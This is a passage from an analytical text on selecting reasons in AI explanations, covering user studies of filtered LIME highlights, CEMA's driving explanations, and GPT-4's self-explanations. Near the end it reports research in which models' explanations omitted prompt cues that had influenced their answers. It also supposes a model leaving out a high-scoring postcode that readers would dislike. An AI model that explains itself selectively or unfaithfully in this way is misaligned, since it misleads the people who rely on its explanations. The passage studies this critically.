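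Selecting by abnormality works only if the recipient knows enough to be surprised. A credit analyst would notice if a model relied on the day of the week an application arrived, but a first-time borrower might assume this was normal. This is a reason to give auditors the complete scores even when applicants receive a short list.

Features that nobody finds odd can also leave a reader badly informed. Under Rule 1, a lender that chose as people usually do would tell the applicant only about her missed payment. That explanation would be true, since the model did use the missed payment, and it would suit the lender by making the refusal seem like her own fault. But she wouldn't learn that she could have got the card by opening an account.

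## Building human criteria into the selection

Feature scores don't record what a reader finds relevant, surprising or possible to change. A lender that wants to use one of these criteria to choose which reasons to give has to get that information elsewhere, either by asking people or by applying a formula from the psychology of causal selection to the model.

### Asking readers what is relevant

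*Selective Explanations*, a 2023 paper by Vivian Lai and colleagues, describes a way to add people's preferences to any method that scores features. People first look at a few example cases and say which features they want to hear about. A second model learns from their answers and predicts which features they would want in each new case. The display then emphasises those features without changing any scores.

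What to ask people depends on why they need the explanation. An auditor looking for racial bias needs the relevant features, including postcodes as well as race, while an engineer investigating a model's repeated mistakes may need the surprising ones. Lai and colleagues add a third goal to relevance and abnormality, *changeability*, which favours features the reader can change. A refused borrower might hear about frequent credit applications before a low income, because applying less often is easier than earning much more.

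They built and tested a system for relevance only. Its users judged whether film reviews were favourable, with help from a classifier based on the language model BERT. Lai and colleagues deliberately trained the classifier on just 200 reviews so that it would make mistakes, and it got 85.2% of test reviews right. The system works as follows:

1. LIME scores the words in a review, and the display highlights the ten with the highest scores. Blue words count towards a favourable verdict and red ones towards an unfavourable one, with darker shades for larger scores.
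2. Before the task begins, people go through ten example reviews and indicate which words matter for judging them.
3. A logistic regression learns from these answers, about 100 per person. It represents each word by numbers that reflect its meaning, so it can also make predictions about words that nobody marked.
4. For each new review, the display greys out any of the ten words that the regression predicts the reader would find irrelevant.

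The regression assumes that a word is equally relevant in every review, which is a serious simplification. The words at the top of the greyed-out list included "not" and "no", which can reverse the meaning of the words after them. In a review that calls a film "not bad", the system could therefore grey out "not", even though the verdict depends on it.

### Two studies with film reviews

For the first study, Lai and colleagues recruited 118 participants online in the United States and divided them into three groups. One group saw all ten highlighted words. The other two saw some of the words greyed out according to their own preferences. To give those preferences, one of these groups wrote down the words it considered important in the example reviews, and the other agreed or disagreed with words the system had already highlighted. All participants then judged the same 20 reviews, half of which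 the classifier got wrong.

Greying out words had no significant effect on accuracy (p = 0.09) or on over-reliance, which means accepting the classifier's prediction when it is wrong (p = 0.06). If anything, the people who wrote down their own words did slightly worse than the rest. They had given the regression an average of only 11.1 different words each to learn from, compared with 51.9 for those who reacted to highlighted words. They also wrote mostly words of praise. None of their ten most common words was negative, and the resulting filters often greyed out "best" and "like".

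Both groups that saw greyed-out words found the classifier more useful than the control group did, but they also found the work more mentally demanding. The choice of reviews limited what the study could detect, because participants' mistakes were heavily concentrated in two of the 20 reviews.

The second study, with 161 participants, needed no personal input because it used one filter for everybody, trained on the majority opinion of those who had reacted to highlighted words in the first study. Some participants judged the original 20 reviews and others judged randomly drawn reviews. The classifier was again wrong half of the time. The table gives the results for the random reviews.

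| | All ten words highlighted | Irrelevant words greyed out |
|---|---|---|
| Correct judgments | 74.6% | 81.8% |
| Agreement with the classifier | 69.0% | 63.3% |
| Over-reliance | 44.4% | 31.5% |

All three differences were statistically significant. But on the original 20 reviews, neither accuracy nor over-reliance changed significantly, and the trend was slightly unfavourable, as in the first study. Lai and colleagues attribute this to the fixed set of reviews, which is plausible given how the mistakes were distributed. Still, only one of three comparisons showed better decisions, with about 40 people in each group.

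Because the classifier was right exactly half of the time, we can also calculate how often people accepted its correct verdicts. This rate rose only from 93.6% to 95.1%, so almost all of the improvement came from people rejecting wrong verdicts, which is what an explanation for a decision-maker should achieve.

The improvement would be smaller in ordinary use, where the classifier is right 85.2% of the time. If people responded to right and wrong verdicts as they did in the study, greying out words would raise their accuracy from about 88% to 91%. Even that may be optimistic, because people could become less watchful when mistakes are rarer.

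### Why greying out words may have helped

One of the reviews praises a performance by the young singer Deanna Durbin, but the classifier called it negative. The original highlights included "this" and "to" in red, and a filter trained on reactions to highlighted words greyed them out. Among the random reviews that the classifier got wrong, the share of highlighted words that supported the correct answer rose from 35.9% to 43.5%. For reviews it got right, the share rose only from 77.7% to 79.2%.

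Lai and colleagues suggest that this happened because people know which words ought to matter in a film review. A filter based on their opinions tends to de-emphasize words that the classifier should not have used. The same filter might not help with tasks that people understand poorly, so Lai and colleagues recommend asking experts about those.

Readers could also have benefited without thinking much about the words. They may have gone with whichever colour was more common, or taken a large amount of grey as a warning that the classifier was unreliable. To separate these possibilities, a study would need one group that saw the irrelevant words unmarked and another that saw words greyed out at random. Neither study had these groups. They also had no group that saw only the verdict, so we don't know whether people did better with the improved explanations than they would have with none.

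People's opinions of the system didn't match how well they performed with it. In the first study, they found it more useful when it reflected their own input, although they made no better decisions. In the second, where other people's input trained the filter, those who judged random reviews made better decisions but didn't find the system significantly more useful. Only people's feeling of understanding the classifier improved in both studies. A lender that chose between explanations by asking applicants how useful they were could therefore pick the wrong one.

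### Surprise and changeability

The other two goals would need different questions. People may find it hard to list, unprompted, the features a model should not use. Lai and colleagues therefore suggest showing them explanations and asking which parts are surprising, preferably in cases where the model made a mistake. The display could then keep the original explanation and add marks to the surprising parts.

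How easily a feature can be changed varies more from person to person, so a majority opinion may not be useful. One applicant could easily open an account with the lender, while another might lack the necessary documents. The system also needs information about what a person would have to do to change an entry, and how that would affect the other entries.

In the card example, a changeability filter would emphasise the declined applicant's missing account under both rules, even though opening an account would get her accepted only under Rule 1.

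A search through reversing sets can distinguish these cases, which a filter on individual features can't do. Fernández-Loría and colleagues' method already lets the user give each feature a cost. If we give the missed payment an infinite cost, the method correctly finds the missing account under Rule 1 and nothing that the applicant can change under Rule 2.

### Simulating what else could have happened

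In *Causal Explanations for Sequential Decision-Making in Multi-Agent Systems*, Gyevnar, Wang and colleagues (2024) took their criterion from psychology rather than asking each reader for preferences. Their system, CEMA, explains a self-driving car's actions in traffic. CEMA uses Quillien and Lucas's theory that people imagine other ways an event could have gone and select the causes that vary most closely with the outcome.

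Suppose another vehicle cuts in front of a self-driving car and slows down. The car moves into the next lane, and a passenger asks why. CEMA simulates the situation 100 times from a point before the lane change, using the car's own software for predicting traffic and planning a route. The other vehicle slows down in only some of the runs, and CEMA records whether the car changes lanes in each one.

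It then looks for reasons in the surrounding traffic and in the car's own aims. For the traffic, it fits a logistic regression that predicts the lane change from yes-or-no facts about the vehicles, such as whether one of them was slower than the car, and treats the facts with the largest weights as the main causes. For the car's aims, it compares the runs with and without a lane change on measures such as travel time and collisions. The passenger learns that changing lanes will shorten the journey and, after asking why, that the other vehicle will be slower than the car.

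This is close to what LIME does, since both methods fit a simple model to many altered versions of a case. But CEMA's alternatives all develop from the actual traffic situation, so they avoid most of the impossible combinations that LIME can produce. They also stay fairly close to what happened, as the theory requires. The match with the theory is only approximate, because Quillien and Lucas's measure also depends on how much a cause varies across the imagined alternatives, and logistic regression weights don't reflect this.

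Gyevnar and colleagues tested CEMA in four simulated driving scenarios for which expert explanations already existed, and the causes it found agreed with the experts'. When they enlarged the lane-changing scenario to 20 vehicles, with 180 facts to choose from, CEMA still identified the most important causes. It also gave consistent results with fewer simulations and less accurate predictions of what other drivers would do. However, four scenarios is a small sample, and the experts were the developers of the planning software, two of whom also worked on CEMA.

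To compare CEMA's explanations with human ones, Gyevnar and colleagues asked 54 people to explain the car's behaviour in their own words. Other participants rated these explanations for quality, and the researchers pooled the 25 highest-rated for each scenario with five from CEMA. Another 200 people each rated ten explanations per scenario, drawn at random from the pool, on a five-point scale. About half of this last group saw CEMA's explanations in bold.

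Overall, the human explanations scored 0.16 points lower than CEMA's, which was not a significant difference. When CEMA's explanations were unmarked, the gap was a significant 0.22 points. Matching the best explanations from ordinary people is a good result, but it shows only that readers liked CEMA's explanations. We can't attribute this to how CEMA selects causes, because the explanations also differed in wording.

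Half of the 200 participants answered questions about their trust in self-driving cars before rating the explanations, and the other half answered them afterwards. Trust was 0.11 points higher in the second group. That group had read human explanations as well as CEMA's, so the difference can't be credited to CEMA alone. People who liked CEMA's explanations also trusted the cars more, but those who already trusted the cars may have rated the explanations more generously.

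No participant had to decide whether to accept an action that could be a mistake. An explanation that raises trust is useful if the car drives well and harmful if it doesn't, so a test of over-reliance would have been more informative.

### Do people prefer a short list?

Systems that select features assume that people want only a few of them. Ahn, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Human-centered explanation does not fit all*, tested this assumption with answers from 698 people in an online survey. Each participant read one of six stories about an automated decision, such as a refused loan, a medical diagnosis or a film recommendation, then ranked six explanations of that decision.

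One explanation listed all the causes. Three were short and contrastive: one described how the person's details would have had to differ for a different decision, one compared the person with somebody who got the opposite decision, and one compared the person with their own past. The remaining two compared the person with somebody who got the same decision, one briefly and the other in detail.

Across all the stories, people ranked the complete explanation highest overall and for sufficiency, understandability, usefulness and trust, though they found it harder to pick out the important information in it. The exception was the refused loan, where people preferred the explanation of what would have had to be different for the loan to be approved and the comparison with a successful applicant.

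This result counts against assuming that shorter explanations are always better. However, all the short explanations in the survey involved a comparison, and some participants said they disliked comparisons, especially with other people. We therefore can't tell whether people objected to the missing information or to the comparison.

The "complete" explanation must also have been fairly short, because participants answered the whole survey in a median of 11.6 minutes. Their preference for it is therefore weak evidence about explanations of a model with more than 130 factors, like COMPAS.

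In 135 of the written comments, people referred to particular features when explaining their rankings, and they often favoured explanations that named the features they already believed were important. In the loan story, these were usually employment and income. An explanation can therefore be more popular because it names features the reader expects, whether or not the model relied on them much. The survey measured only opinions, so it could not show whether the highest-ranked explanations helped anyone understand the decisions.

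### Understanding an explanation and using it

Alvarez-Melis and colleagues checked understanding more directly for the weight-of-evidence method, but on a much smaller scale. They based the design of their explanations on research into how people explain. Each explanation contrasts the predicted outcome with its alternatives, breaks the argument into simple parts and leaves out minor facts. They then observed ten machine-learning practitioners using a tool that produced these explanations.

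After a tutorial of about 40 minutes, the practitioners answered questions about a model that used 59 features to sort news articles into six categories. They could choose between scores for single features and scores for groups of related features. They could also see the evidence all at once or in steps that each ruled out a few categories.

Seven of the ten participants struggled with the starting odds, meaning how likely each category was before the model processed the article. The method shows these odds separately, but most participants ignored them or used them incorrectly. They still managed to answer questions for which the odds mattered. Two participants gave wrong answers because they confused a negative weight of evidence with a negative feature value.

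The sequence of steps worked better. Seven participants used it to answer questions about why the model had rejected certain categories, and one called it a "story of how the prediction was made". Participants showed no clear preference between single features and groups. They all switched between the two, using groups for an overview and single features for detail.

That pattern suggests that designers of explanations don't have to choose between a short list and a complete one. The evidence is thin, however, because ten participants are too few for a statistical test and none of them used LIME or SHAP for comparison. They were also specialists who had a long tutorial, unlike an applicant who gets a refusal letter.

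Cau and Spano (2025), in *Exploring the impact of explainable AI and cognitive capabilities on users’ decisions*, studied the decisions people make with an explanation. Their 288 participants acted as loan officers, accepting or rejecting eight applications after eight practice cases, with a bonus for correct decisions. Each participant had one of six kinds of help:

- no AI at all
- the AI's recommendation, its confidence in that recommendation and its general accuracy
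- the same, with the three most similar past applications
- the same, with a SHAP chart of how much each of the eleven features contributed
- the same, with a rule from Anchors
- the same, with three altered versions of the application that would have received the opposite recommendation

Cau and Spano expected the SHAP chart to produce the most accurate decisions, but it brought no improvement over the other kinds of AI help. The altered applications did better, although participants found them harder to understand. When the AI was right, seeing these applications led people to follow its recommendation more often and with less mental effort. Cau and Spano also report an increase in overall accuracy, though in one place they call it only a potential improvement.

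This result fits the view that reversing sets suit questions about decisions better than scores do. The SHAP chart showed all eleven features and left participants to select among them, while the altered applications highlighted only the values that differed. But the two displays also differed in layout and the kind of information they gave, so selection may not explain the result.

The AI's stated confidence also strongly affected how much people relied on the AI, and they relied on it more when confidence was high. Yet in the eight cases that counted, the AI was right in only two of the four high-confidence cases, compared with three of the four low-confidence ones. Selecting reasons carefully could do little good if readers decide mainly by the AI's stated confidence.

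Understandability did not match accuracy in this experiment, just as perceived usefulness did not match accuracy with the film reviews. In both cases, asking people what they thought of an explanation would not have identified the one that helped them most.

### Letting a language model choose the reasons

A language model can write a selective explanation without a separate filter. For example, Tekkesinoglu and Kunze's system gives a language model the importance scores for an image and has it answer questions in ordinary sentences. The model selects which scores to mention, and its training on human writing may lead it to select as people do.

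Kunz and Kuhlmann (2024), in *Properties and Challenges of LLM-Generated Explanations*, looked for such habits in GPT-4's explanations of its own answers. They chose 200 instructions that seemed to call for an explanation, and three people rated the model's responses. At least two of the three found an explanation in 137 responses. Of these, 79 listed contributing factors and 86 included examples or other illustrations. Kunz and Kuhlmann connect the listing of factors with the human habit of selecting a few causes. None of the explanations misled by arguing for a wrong answer.

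The raters could judge whether an explanation made sense, but not whether the factors in it had influenced GPT-4's answer. Kunz and Kuhlmann cite an experiment in which Turpin and colleagues put superficial cues into prompts. The cues affected the models' answers, but the explanations never mentioned them.

Giving the language model a list of scores would reduce this problem, because a reader could check each reason against the list, but would not remove it. A model that had learned which reasons people like could still choose those from the list and leave out a postcode with a high score, without writing anything false.

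### Greying out or removing

Any filter that learns from readers' preferences has the same risk. People in the survey by Ahn and colleagues often favoured explanations that agreed with their beliefs, and a relevance filter is designed to find the features readers have in mind. If it removes all other features, it can hide a model's errors, such as the newsgroup classifier's reliance on "Posting".

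Greying out features reduces this problem, because the reader can still see what the filter marks as unimportant. Under Rule 1, for example, Shapley values with the population reference give the declined applicant's missed payment 0.81 and her missing account 0.11. A changeability filter that removed the missed payment would leave only the 0.11 to explain her refusal. If the filter greyed out the missed payment instead, she would see both numbers and could tell that the account was easier to change but, by this measure, a smaller reason for the refusal.

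Lai and colleagues acknowledge that hiding features makes an explanation less faithful. Where faithfulness is critical, as in debugging, they recommend leaving the original explanation intact and highlighting the features that match the reader's preferences. They also ask who provides the preferences. A company could choose a panel whose opinions suit it, and readers couldn't tell from the display.

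Even with greying out, the reader sees only the features kept in the first selection. The film review system started from LIME's ten highest-scoring words, which were chosen without any human criterion. A suspicious word in eleventh place would not appear, even in grey. A system that looked for abnormal features would need to apply its criterion to the full list of scores before shortening it.

A refusal letter is a harder case because it has so little room. In the invented refusal with eight scored features, an applicant could probably change the card balance, the share of the limit in use, the recent credit applications and the loan amount, which together make up 51 of the 100 points. A letter that gave only these four reasons would be practical and true, but it would leave out the late payment, which has the highest score, so the lender could hardly call them the principal reasons for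 the refusal. The lender could instead list the late payment first and then say which of the other reasons the applicant can still change.
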